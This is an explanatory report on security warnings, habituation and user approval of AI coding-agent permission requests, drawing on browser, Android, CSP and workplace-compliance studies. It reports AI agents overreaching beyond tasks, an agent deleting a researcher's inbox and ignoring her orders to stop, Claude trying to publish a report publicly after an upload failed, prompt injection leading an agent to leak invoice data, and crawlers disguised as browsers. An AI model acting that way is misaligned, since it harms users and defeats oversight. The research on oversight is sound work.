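Chrome's click-through rate for certificate warnings was more than twice Firefox's, but some of the gap arose because Chrome repeated warnings more often. By default, Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a site's certificate and didn't show the warning there again, while Chrome showed it on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site with a bad certificate but visits a second such site nine times. That person would click through one of two warnings (50%) in Firefox and nine of ten (90%) in Chrome.

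Chrome also did not let users continue to certain important sites, such as PayPal, if the certificate was wrong. This protected people, but it left out of the count some warnings that they would probably have heeded. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this exclusion could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. The Firefox figure is also less certain because it comes from only about 11,000 warnings, all in test versions of the browser.

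Requiring extra clicks made little difference to whether people dismissed warnings. Firefox users had to click three times to get past a certificate warning, and 84% of those who made the first two clicks also made the third. Chrome users dismissed malware warnings more often than Firefox users did, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one. People usually seem to decide once and then click as many times as they have to.

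Some users seem to have thought about the warnings. Firefox users who opened the last dialog box before continuing unticked the option to remember their choice about a fifth of the time, presumably because they didn't fully trust the site. But Chrome users rarely asked for a longer explanation, clicking "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of certificate warnings.

The warnings that people heeded most were nearly always correct, and in Chrome they were also less common than certificate errors. Both kinds of warning filled the whole page, so size alone can't explain why people heeded one more than the other. People also had to believe the warning. The click-through rate for Chrome's malware warnings varied by week from 11% to 25%. Akhawe and Felt suspect that it rose when a well-known site accidentally loaded an advertisement from a dangerous address, because people trusted the site more than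 the browser's warning, even though the warning was correct.

### Chrome's new certificate warning

*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google then tried to improve Chrome's certificate warning. The team mainly wanted people to understand the warning, but wanted those who didn't to turn back anyway.

The old warning was headed "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" and its text mentioned servers, operating systems and security credentials. The new warning was headed "Your connection is not private", followed by one sentence saying that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards.

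To test the wording, the researchers collected 7,537 answers to short online surveys. One question asked what might happen if somebody ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two choices. The correct answer, that a hacker might read the email, was chosen by 38% of people with the old wording and 49% with the new, about what guessing would produce. People also still overestimated what was at risk. Most of those shown a warning for a bank's website thought a hacker could see everything on a list that included documents on their own computer.

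The design had a much larger effect than the words. Google tried several versions on users of Chrome's test releases for a month in 2014. With the old warning, 30.9% of people turned back. Putting the new words into the old design raised this only to 32.1%, but with the new design as well it was 58.3%. In the new design, the button for leaving was bright blue, and people had to click "Advanced" to find the link for continuing. (Hiding this link probably contributed less than the rest of the design, since earlier experiments had found that such hurdles raised the share who turned back by between 2 and 15 points.)

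When Google released the new warning to everyone, the share of users who turned back rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. Vance's students had become much less careful in three weeks, but they saw several permission screens a day. Most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month, which was probably too few to form a habit.

So Google got many more people to turn back without getting them to understand the danger. This is good when there is an attack, but Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which warnings were real. If most were false alarms, most of the additional people who turned back were avoiding a harmless site, which is a false block for the site's owner. The owner can at least fix it by installing a proper certificate, which became free soon afterwards through Let's Encrypt.

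Felt and colleagues also worried that some people wouldn't find the hidden link or would switch to another browser. They monitored Chrome's help pages and saw no complaints from people who couldn't find the link. This is only mildly reassuring, because people who give up on a site or switch browsers have little reason to complain to Google.

### Showing fewer requests

Better design helps, but habituation research also supports the simpler remedy of interrupting people less often. After their install-screen study, Felt and colleagues recommended that Android stop showing permissions that carry no clear risk, such as connecting to a Bluetooth device. Akhawe and Felt advised designers to estimate how many times a new warning would appear before introducing it.

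Even when a designer follows this advice, other programs can make people pay less attention to the designer's warnings. In an online experiment, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019, *The Fog of Warnings*) repeatedly showed people an ordinary notification unrelated to security. When a security warning then appeared for the first time, these people paid less attention to it and were less likely to follow it. The effect depended on how much the warning looked like the notification, and the researchers concluded that general tiredness wasn't the cause.

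A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports three more experiments, two in the field and one with brain imaging. It found that designers can reduce the effect by making security warnings look different from ordinary notifications, or by having people respond to them differently. Without such changes, a developer who sends many trivial notifications gets more visits to the app, while users become less likely to notice a warning from their bank or browser.

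Google has reduced the number of pop-ups in which websites ask to send notifications. In 2020 Chrome began replacing some of them with a small icon in the address bar, for people who usually refuse such requests and on sites where few visitors accept them. The rule is still default-deny, because the site can't send notifications unless the user clicks the icon and agrees, but people no longer have to dismiss a pop-up. The drawback is that someone who would want the notifications may never notice the icon.

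## Do people check what AI agents ask to do?

Most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month, but an AI agent can send dozens of permission requests in an afternoon. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code still asked by default before every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of the 21 production agent systems it examined have the user approve individual actions while the agent works.

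Wang and colleagues argue for keeping a person involved because users know what they want, while a model has to infer it from vague instructions like "fix this bug". They add that an attacker who can fool the agent may also be able to fool a second model that checks it. But they also say that frequent approval requests turn users into "OK-button machines". Users' knowledge of what they want protects them only if they read the request and can tell from it what the agent is about to do.

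### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks such a high rate suggests that many people approve requests without reading them. That may be true, but careful users would also approve nearly every request, because most are probably for routine steps such as running a test or saving a file the user asked the agent to change.

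Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, c the catch rate, and f the share of harmless requests that users refuse anyway, perhaps because they want the job done differently. Then

approval rate = (1 − h)(1 − f) + h(1 − c)

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and users refuse 3% of the harmless ones. They will approve 96.9% of all requests if they catch every harmful one, and 97.0% if they catch none. The approval rate is therefore almost useless for estimating how many harmful requests users catch.

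Claude Code can also show the user a plan for a whole task before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans. So they are willing to say no, and they probably read plans more closely than commands. But a plan is easier to reject because it describes the job in ordinary language, and users may reject it for reasons unrelated to danger, such as disliking the proposed design. Users who have already corrected a plan should also find less to object to in the commands that carry it out.

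Someone who approves every command may be supervising the agent in other ways. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it live and reviewed the results. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions found that experienced users let Claude Code approve more of its own actions but also interrupted it more often. Watching the agent and reviewing its work can be effective for a bug, which the user can fix later, but they don't help if the agent has already sent a password to a stranger.

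### One dangerous command in each session

To measure directly how often people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

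Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers also missed more of the dangerous commands that came late in a session. They caught about 17% of those that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Habituation would produce this pattern, and Anthropic had already described "approval fatigue" among its users. But each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the command would appear. If the choice wasn't random, testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests, which would exaggerate the decline.

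It is harder to explain why about 83% of Anthropic's testers missed a dangerous command early in the session, before they had seen many requests. The students in Vance and colleagues' app-store experiment did far better at first, refusing 87% of the forbidden apps, but they knew exactly what to look for and saw it often. Anthropic's testers had no list of what to refuse and saw only one dangerous command. They may also have been used to clicking "yes" in their ordinary work.

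The setting probably also lowered the catch rate, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or projects at risk. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 82.2% of the software practitioners surveyed were more willing to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Testers who assumed that the study's computer held nothing valuable were correct, even if they may have been careless. But the catch rate could be lower in real use, because the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual, and because a real attacker would try to make the command look harmless.

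Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default, and a low score for human reviewers supports that change, so it's reasonable to be cautious about the exact figure. But even if people working on their own code caught dangerous commands three times as often as these testers did, they would still approve about 59% of those commands.

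### Rules that mostly said "ask"

People who dislike frequent requests could make some of their decisions in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether this protects people better, with participants who don't work in software.

The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day. The assistant handled email and a calendar in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon, and some tidying up in the evening. It attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the day's tasks. Yan calls the other seven "overreach" because they went beyond what the user had asked for. They included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The experiment did not include an attacker. Participants could see a plain-language description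 of each action, including any amount of money, recipient or data involved.

Yan compared three designs. In one, 34 people approved or refused every action. In another, an automated reviewer approved eight necessary actions and referred the other ten to each of 44 users, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

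| | Asked every time | Automated reviewer first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent deciding | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After Yan adjusted for differences between actions, they blocked 20 percentage points less than the people who decided every case, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 32 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the automated reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let the assistant complete nearly all of its necessary actions, so the people who blocked more overreach weren't refusing everything.

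Participants wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", leaving the decision until the agent made a request. Another 16 were "never" and ten were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. Across all 35, 148 cases of overreach went ahead. Users had approved 133 of them by hand, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

"Ask" rules don't fully explain the result, though, because the people who decided every case effectively had "ask" rules for everything. The difference came from how users answered the requests. The rule writers approved about 67% of the overreach they saw, while the group that decided every case approved 40%. If the rule writers had also approved 40%, they would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, slightly more than the group that decided every case.

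Some of that gap could come from self-selection, since people who strongly objected to an action could choose "never" and wouldn't see requests for it. But the total for blocked overreach includes those automatic refusals, and the rule writers still did worse. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended, but found a similar result among those who joined earlier.

Yan's experiment can't show why the rule writers approved more. They may have felt that they had already dealt with safety when they set the rules, and so treated any request that still reached them as having passed a check. Haste seems less likely, because they spent about nine seconds on each request, while the people who decided every case spent about eight.

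The answers also suggest that people read the requests. In the group that decided every case, 88% approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. People who clicked without reading would have approved both at about the same rate. Many participants presumably thought the call was a good idea. Yan counts it as overreach because the task didn't include it, but a user might see it as initiative. Without the airport call, the approval rates would be 32% for the people who decided every case and 61% for the rule writers, so the gap between the two groups doesn't depend on that call.

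Some approvals are harder to defend because they contradicted participants' own earlier answers. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about whether an assistant should take certain actions. In 56 cases, a rule writer had answered "never" about an action but later saw a request for it because its category was set to "ask". Rule writers approved 24 of those requests, perhaps because the action seemed more reasonable in context or because they just wanted to get on with the day.

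People also had understandable reasons to avoid firm rules. For private data, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", even though all the actions in that category were overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing necessary. They couldn't have known what the assistant would try to do. In the other three categories, just six "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions. A narrower rule, such as one that allows messages to a known colleague, would avoid some of these false blocks and might be easier to commit to.

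An 11-minute session with no real money or email at stake is limited evidence. It was probably too short for much habituation, and the rules might save more time over a longer period. But participants in all three groups said they felt in control, including the rule writers, who had let through about 60% of the overreach.

### What programmers say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about their everyday work and then surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly getting similar requests.

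It is difficult to square the 47.7% with Anthropic's result. Suppose the testers had the same habits as the survey respondents, and only those who read carefully caught anything. The careful readers would then have caught about 28% of the dangerous commands. If some of the others caught any, the careful readers did even worse. Either careful reading often fails, or people overestimate how carefully they read. (The testers may also have been less careful than they would be at work.)

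The survey respondents did have sensible priorities. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Nearly all were more comfortable with an agent that only reads files. More than half would never give an agent full administrative control of the computer, and 62% would never let it see sensitive data.

If people followed these priorities, they could skim the routine requests and save their attention for the few that matter, but they would have to notice those few while skimming. Most of Anthropic's testers didn't notice even a clearly dangerous request.

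Time pressure makes this worse. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which cancelled out the speed that made the agent useful. Another said they had three hours to deliver some work and only tested that the agent's code ran, without reading any of it.

Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through their own contacts, social media and Reddit, so the survey probably overrepresents people with strong opinions about agents. It is more useful for understanding why people's attention varies than for estimating how many read every request.

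### When the user sees no request, or an unhelpful one

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing access to files, most of them from the software site GitHub. The reports run from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. In 158 of them, somebody suffered confirmed harm. The rest described a demonstrated attack or a weakness that could lead to one.

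The user's part in reviewing actions contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the agent was running with automatic approval, so the user saw no request to read. Zhong and colleagues say that people accept this risk because the alternative is to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 reports, a request did appear but didn't tell the user enough. (Some reports had both problems.)

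Users can also believe that an agent will ask for permission when nothing forces it to. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and ignored her when she told it to stop. Her instruction was in ordinary language, and the software around the agent didn't enforce it.

The uninformative requests showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs a script that could contain anything, so even a careful reader can't tell from the request what will happen. The agent may not be able to predict the effect either. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent building a program that depends on a malicious package. The request shows an ordinary build command, but the package secretly copies the key that gives access to the user's other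 computers.

Reviewing the agent's work afterwards only partly remedies the harm. Where the reports make it clear, users noticed it immediately in 83% of cases, but in 40% they couldn't recover everything they had lost.

Nobody can calculate a catch rate from these reports because they don't record how often users refused a harmful request. Someone who has lost their files is also much more likely to write about it than someone who clicked "no" and carried on working. Closer attention would have helped in only some of the reported cases, since often there was no request to read or the request concealed the danger.

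### Attention or information?

Anthropic's testers seem to have failed mainly through inattention, since the command on the screen was clearly dangerous, at least in Anthropic's judgement. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people improve when given more information.

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice details into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. To spot the problem, the user has to know how the agent made the file.

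Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four versions of a permission request. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. People who saw a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests, while those who saw its exact details approved 43.3%. Adding the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps reduced this to 32.5%. The last version connected the relevant steps in a short statement of what the action would do, and people who saw it approved 24.2%. The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance, but the drop from the short description to the log is substantial.

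Information clearly helped these volunteers, but it took time to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 39 seconds with the log. At those speeds, 100 requests a day would take about 27 minutes with the description and 64 minutes with the log. A busy programmer might well stop reading the logs and lose the benefit. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers also had much more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one dangerous request in a thousand.

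Being better informed may also make people more cautious about legitimate requests, so that they refuse more of them. Volunteers given the short description approved 110 of 120 legitimate requests, and those given the statement of consequences approved 103 of 120. The difference is small and could easily be chance.

People can also miss a problem when they are paying attention and have the means to find it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent wrote code with a hidden mistake that the supplied checks did not catch. The study tested how people review finished work rather than how they answer permission requests, but it shows how checking can fail.

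The programmers completed 71 tasks that had a hidden mistake. They made at least one check beyond the required ones in 65 tasks, but fixed the mistake in only 28 of the 71. Often they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In a billing task, the code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have shown that the balance wasn't zero, but the programmer had to think of trying it. In five tasks, the programmer ran a test that exposed the mistake but didn't realise what the result meant. Programmers rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the mistake in place.

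Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence that alertness fades quickly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is fairly weak evidence. But if one success is enough to make people relax, a long series of harmless permission requests presumably would too.

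The evidence conflicts on whether expertise helps people catch problems. Advanced programmers in this study fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes, and beginners 17%. But in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), technical professionals were slightly less likely than other users to notice that an attacker had compromised their agent, though the difference could be due to chance. Li and colleagues suggest that experts focus on the quality of an agent's work and take its honesty for granted. The two tasks also need different skills, since knowing Python helps people find a bug in a Python function but doesn't necessarily help them suspect an agent that seems to be doing a good job.

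Li and colleagues also compared ways of warning their 303 participants. Of those who saw just a general notice at the start, only 8.6% realized something was wrong. This rose to 20% with a reminder beside every answer. The most effective warning was an alert that appeared when the agent produced something suspicious and made users acknowledge it before continuing, but even then only 25% noticed the attack.

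Attention and information therefore both matter, and improving one can make the other worse. A longer request gives users more information but takes more time to read, so they are less likely to read the next one. Showing fewer requests would leave more time for each, but somebody would have to decide which ones are safe to drop. The problem was different in Yan's study, where participants saw clear descriptions and seem to have read them, but many were willing to approve things they hadn't asked for.

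Even someone who carefully reads a complete request may not be able to tell whether to trust a newcomer. Suppose the agent asks the developer with the broken printer whether it may send the office's address and telephone number to the new repair firm's booking tool. The request is accurate and says exactly where the information will go, but the developer still can't tell whether the firm is honest, because it has no record to check. A cautious developer might refuse for that reason, while a distracted one would probably click "yes". A new firm, whether honest or fraudulent, is therefore more likely to get the booking from someone who isn't paying attention.

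## How do people and companies get around lists that block them?

A developer who can't get the repair firm's booking tool onto the company's list can wait for an administrator, give up, or book another way, which is often easy. If the developer sends the office's details to the firm from a personal account, for instance, the list doesn't protect the company, and the company has no record of what happened.

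### Who bears the delay and who bears the risk

In *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013) presented a scenario to employees of an energy company and got 1,256 responses. In it, a group has to share a large set of files before a deadline, but some members don't have permission to open them, and getting permission takes about a week. The most popular answer, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the whole restricted archive to everyone on the group's mailing list. The same people rated the severity of this policy breach as four out of five.

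The survey can't show how many people would have waited, because all four options involved breaking the rules. The 32.6% figure also isn't far above the 25% that an even split would give. The written comments are more informative. Most commenters described missing the deadline as a definite and severe loss, and the security breach as only a possible one.

The two losses also fall on different people. Let D be what the delay costs the employee, w the trouble of the workaround (including any fear of punishment), p the chance that it leads to harm, and L the loss if it does. If the employee bears only a share s of that loss, going around the rule pays for them when

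D > w + s × p × L

If nobody else suffers from the delay, the workaround is worthwhile for everyone taken together only when

D > w + p × L

Suppose the delay would cost $500 and the workaround $5, and there is one chance in 1,000 of a leak that costs $1 million. The expected loss from a leak is $1,000. An employee who bears 1% of it compares $500 with $15 and sends the email, although the total cost is $1,005. If the leak would cost only $100,000, the total falls to $105, and the email is the right decision for everyone. In that case the rule is the mistake. (These numbers are invented.)

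The security team that keeps the list has the opposite bias, because it gets the blame for a leak while someone else misses the deadline. Sasse's *Designing for the Human Element in Security* quotes the researcher Cormac Herley's complaint that "security people value users' time at zero".

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules for their paper *The Compliance Budget*. They found that people weigh the drawbacks and benefits they see for themselves and for the company. The researchers called people's limited willingness to comply a "compliance budget", and argued that a company should manage it as carefully as a financial budget.

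According to Sasse, the burden builds up across tasks, and the burden people perceive matters more than what an observer would measure. Examples include spending 30 minutes a day logging in and two hours a month updating passwords. Someone who has already put up with all that may refuse to fill in even a short form to get a new tool approved. A reasonable new rule can therefore reduce compliance with older ones. Seventeen interviews make this idea plausible, but they can't show how much burden any one person will tolerate.

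Some people do less work instead of breaking the rule. Sasse mentions employees who stop answering email from home, do without a company laptop, or avoid working with outside organisations. These choices leave no security incident to investigate. Avoiding outside organisations is also bad for newcomers.

### Shadow security

Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company in Britain and the United States. They use "shadow security" to mean the measures employees devise when they want to protect the company but think they can't follow its official rules.

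Of the 118 employees, 53 said that security measures had stopped them from doing their main job, and 43 described using unapproved practices in response. Slow technical support had led 38 to find their own solutions. One employee described a new team member who used other people's accounts for about four months and got his own access when he was about to leave. Another was waiting for outside documents that the company's security system blocked. A third had learned from colleagues how to get such files through.

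Most of these people weren't careless. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. One employee copied files to an unencrypted memory stick because it was quicker than following the policy, and then deleted them. Kirlappos and colleagues (2013) point out that this gives a false sense of security, because many employees didn't realise that somebody who finds a lost drive can easily recover deleted files.

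Managers often went along with the workarounds. The 2013 paper argues that companies encourage them by rewarding employees for productivity and rarely carrying out the punishments they threaten. It mentions one company that threatened instant dismissal for any breach of its main security rules, but would have had to dismiss half of its workforce every month to enforce this.

The two papers seem to draw on largely the same interviews, so they don't confirm each other. The employees volunteered in response to a company newsletter, and the counts depend on how the researchers sorted their answers. The 2013 paper reports that half of the employees shared passwords to give colleagues quick access, while the 2014 paper counts only 13 people who described using someone else's account because official access was slow. The categories aren't identical, but the gap is large enough that neither figure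 is a good estimate of how common account sharing is. The interviews are better evidence of why people do it.

They also weaken Saltzer and Schroeder's argument that wrongful refusals are noticed quickly. That argument would have users like these employees complain. Some did, and eight said nobody seemed to take any notice. But an employee who has found a workaround has little reason to complain. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that a company may take the resulting silence as proof that its rules are working.

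### Users widen their own rules

Claude Code users can avoid permission requests by changing their own settings. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a request. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed a program such as Python, which can carry out almost any instruction. It considers these two kinds of rule practically equivalent.

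It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, about 48% of active users had allowed nearly everything. If they are shares of rule-writers, the figure is about 24%. Some of these users probably didn't intend to, because a rule that names one program looks narrow. A user who wrote one to stop being asked about a harmless script may not have realised how much else it covers.

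Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users had used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% is weaker evidence, because choosing "don't ask again" once for a harmless command is enough for a user to be counted.

Users already approve 97% of requests, so widening the rules to approve all of them changes few answers and saves a lot of clicking. But it also removes the chance to refuse the rare dangerous command.

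One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues sometimes skips the checks from the start. Others give blanket approval but keep certain commands, credentials or sensitive code off limits. In effect, they have replaced a default-deny rule with a default-allow rule and a short blocklist. But 22.4% of the survey respondents refuse to give blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time.

A session without checks may carry little risk if the agent is running on an isolated machine that holds nothing valuable, and Anthropic's figures don't separate those sessions from the rest. The figures also predate August, when auto mode became the default on several plans. Auto mode ignores very broad allow rules, but they take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

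Anthropic published these numbers to support auto mode, but its customers describe the same pressure. Gusto, which makes payroll software, adopted auto mode because permission requests were tiring its engineers and pushing them to bypass the checks entirely. Agents look for other routes too. When Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive at Anthropic, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode stopped it.

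### List-keepers approve too much

A list-keeper can avoid complaints by approving things generously. The best evidence on the effects of doing this comes from website security. In an attack called cross-site scripting, an attacker runs their own code on another organisation's web page, where it can act with the visitor's access. As a second line of defence, the site's owner can send the browser a Content Security Policy, which includes a list of the addresses that scripts may come from. The browser should refuse all other scripts.

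Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues searched a Google index of about 106 billion pages for Content Security Policies (*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, 2016). They found them on roughly 1.7 million hosts (named addresses such as www.example.org). Many hosts used identical policies, so there were 26,011 distinct ones. An attacker could easily bypass 94.7% of these.

Of the 22,425 policies meant to stop malicious scripts, 87.6% allowed any script written directly into the page, where an attacker's code often ends up. This was one of the two main reasons the policies failed. Weichselbaum and colleagues think many site owners chose this setting because their own pages were full of such scripts and would have needed extensive rewriting.

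The second reason was that owners approved whole domains when they needed only a few files from them. If an approved domain also hosts something an attacker can misuse, the browser will accept the attacker's code as coming from a trusted address. Of the 15 domains owners listed most often, 14 had this problem, although for two it mattered only if the policy also contained another loose setting. Nine of the 15 belonged to Google, where all the researchers worked.

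Even among 2,437 policies with no obviously unsafe setting, the researchers could bypass 51%. Their automated checks covered only a few known weaknesses, so the true share was probably higher.

Very short lists were fairly safe, but the researchers could get around 94.8% of policies that listed 12 hosts, the median length. Length matters because a single unsafe entry makes the whole list unsafe. If each entry has an independent 20% chance of being unsafe, a list of three is safe about half the time, but a list of 12 is safe only 7% of the time. An employer who keeps adding tools to an agent's allowlist has the same problem, especially if each approval covers a whole MCP server when employees need only one of its tools.

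Careful owners also struggled with strict policies. Google introduced one for a part of Google Maps that had 4 million monthly users, and had to make five major changes to it during 2015 as the software developed. The list of allowed scripts grew to 15 entries and still had to include at least one unsafe entry.

Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed approving individual scripts instead of addresses. Each time the site sends out a page, it creates a new random code, called a nonce, and attaches it to the scripts it wants to run. An attacker who manages to insert a script can't guess the nonce, so the browser refuses to run it. Another setting, "strict-dynamic", lets an approved script load other scripts that it needs. This is still default-deny, but the owner no longer has to vouch for everything on somebody else's domain. (The owner does have to trust whatever the approved scripts load.)

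Ten years later, most site owners haven't switched. The HTTP Archive, a project that tracks how websites are built, found in 2025 that 21.9% of sites had a Content Security Policy. Among policies with rules about scripts, about 20% used nonces, about 10% used "strict-dynamic", and 92% still included the setting that allows scripts written into the page. Browsers ignore that setting in some of the stricter policies, so fewer than 92% are open to attack.

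Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* (2026) found the unsafe setting in 46.8% of 170,057 policies and nonces in 24.7%. The first figure is probably lower because it covers all policies, including many with no rules about scripts. Report URI, which sells tools for monitoring these policies, says owners keep the setting because removing it means knowing about every script on every page. An owner who misses one could break the site. As with the employees who emailed the files, following the stricter rule causes immediate and obvious trouble, and the benefit may never be visible.

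Nonces seem to work for a company that has the resources to switch to them. Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting* says that cross-site scripting fell from 30% of Google's payouts for reported security flaws in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023, and attributes the drop to Google's adoption of the newer policies. This is only rough evidence of how many attacks the policies prevented, because the share would also fall if Google paid more for other kinds of flaw.

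### Outsiders make themselves look familiar

The developers of new internet protocols faced a similar problem with network equipment. Most internet traffic long relied on TCP, a protocol that splits data into packets and checks that they arrive. Its designers left space in each packet for future optional features. But many networks now contain firewalls and other devices, known as middleboxes, that inspect traffic and may block or change what they don't recognize.

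Honda, Nishida and colleagues (2011), in *Is it Still Possible to Extend TCP?*, sent packets with an unfamiliar TCP option through 142 networks in 24 countries. Most networks let the option through, but 14% removed it from ordinary web traffic, compared with 6% for encrypted web traffic and 4% for traffic on an unassigned port. Seven networks refused all traffic on the unassigned port, with or without the option.

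Much of this was probably accidental. In 16 of the 20 networks that removed the option from web traffic, a proxy was answering on the server's behalf, and the proxy's makers presumably hadn't planned for an option that didn't exist yet. The volunteers who ran the tests came mainly from research projects and the internet standards community, so their networks may not be typical. But even a small failure rate is a serious problem for a new protocol, because users will blame the new software if it fails in one café out of ten. Honda and colleagues concluded that developers could still extend TCP, but only within tight limits.

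A completely new protocol had worse prospects, because middleboxes tended to block it. According to LWN, a Linux news site, Janardhan Iyengar, one of the developers of the QUIC protocol, gave the example of SCTP, which had existed for years but was still blocked too often for anyone to rely on it across the internet. The QUIC developers therefore sent their traffic inside UDP, an older and simpler protocol that most middleboxes already let through. QUIC also encrypts most of the control information that TCP leaves readable, which stops middleboxes from interfering with it. *The QUIC Transport Protocol* (Langley, Riddoch and colleagues, 2017) estimated that 7% of internet traffic already used QUIC.

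QUIC's developers published its design and weren't trying to deceive anyone, but filtering had favoured protocols that looked familiar from outside and revealed as little as possible. This was awkward for network administrators, whose firewalls could learn less about QUIC traffic than about older traffic. Google was unusually well placed to deploy QUIC because it controlled a popular browser and many of the servers. A small company with a good new protocol would have found it much harder.

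*50 Ways to Leak Your Data* (Reardon et al., 2019) describes tests of more than 88,000 Android apps, some of which obtained location data or a phone's identifying numbers without the permission that Android requires. Some apps found the information in a place that Android had left unprotected. Others read it from a place where an app with permission had stored it. Users who had refused permission would have had no sign that an app had obtained the data anyway. The researchers reported the problems to Google, which promised fixes in Android 10.

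The best-known dispute involving an AI company began in August 2025, when Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, of disguising its crawler. Cloudflare said it had set up new websites with instructions for all bots to stay away, asked Perplexity about them, and received detailed answers. It claimed that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, Perplexity fetched pages with software that posed as an ordinary browser. Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed another company's traffic to it. It also argued that an assistant isn't a crawler when it opens a page because a user has just asked about it.

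Outsiders can't easily check whether the first part of the reply is true. The second part is partly reasonable, since the user could have opened the same page in a browser, but it doesn't justify disguising the agent. A website's owner may have good reasons to treat agents differently from people, and can't do so if agents pretend to be people.

Strict rules make disguise more tempting. Cloudflare's default settings can now block an agent that identifies itself from pages with advertisements, while an agent that successfully imitates a browser gets in. Unverified agents have even less to gain by identifying themselves.

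### Does a leaky list still help?

A list can be useful even if some people get around it. Many harmful events are accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder, and a rule can prevent those because nobody is trying to get around it. A list may also stop attackers who try only the most obvious method.

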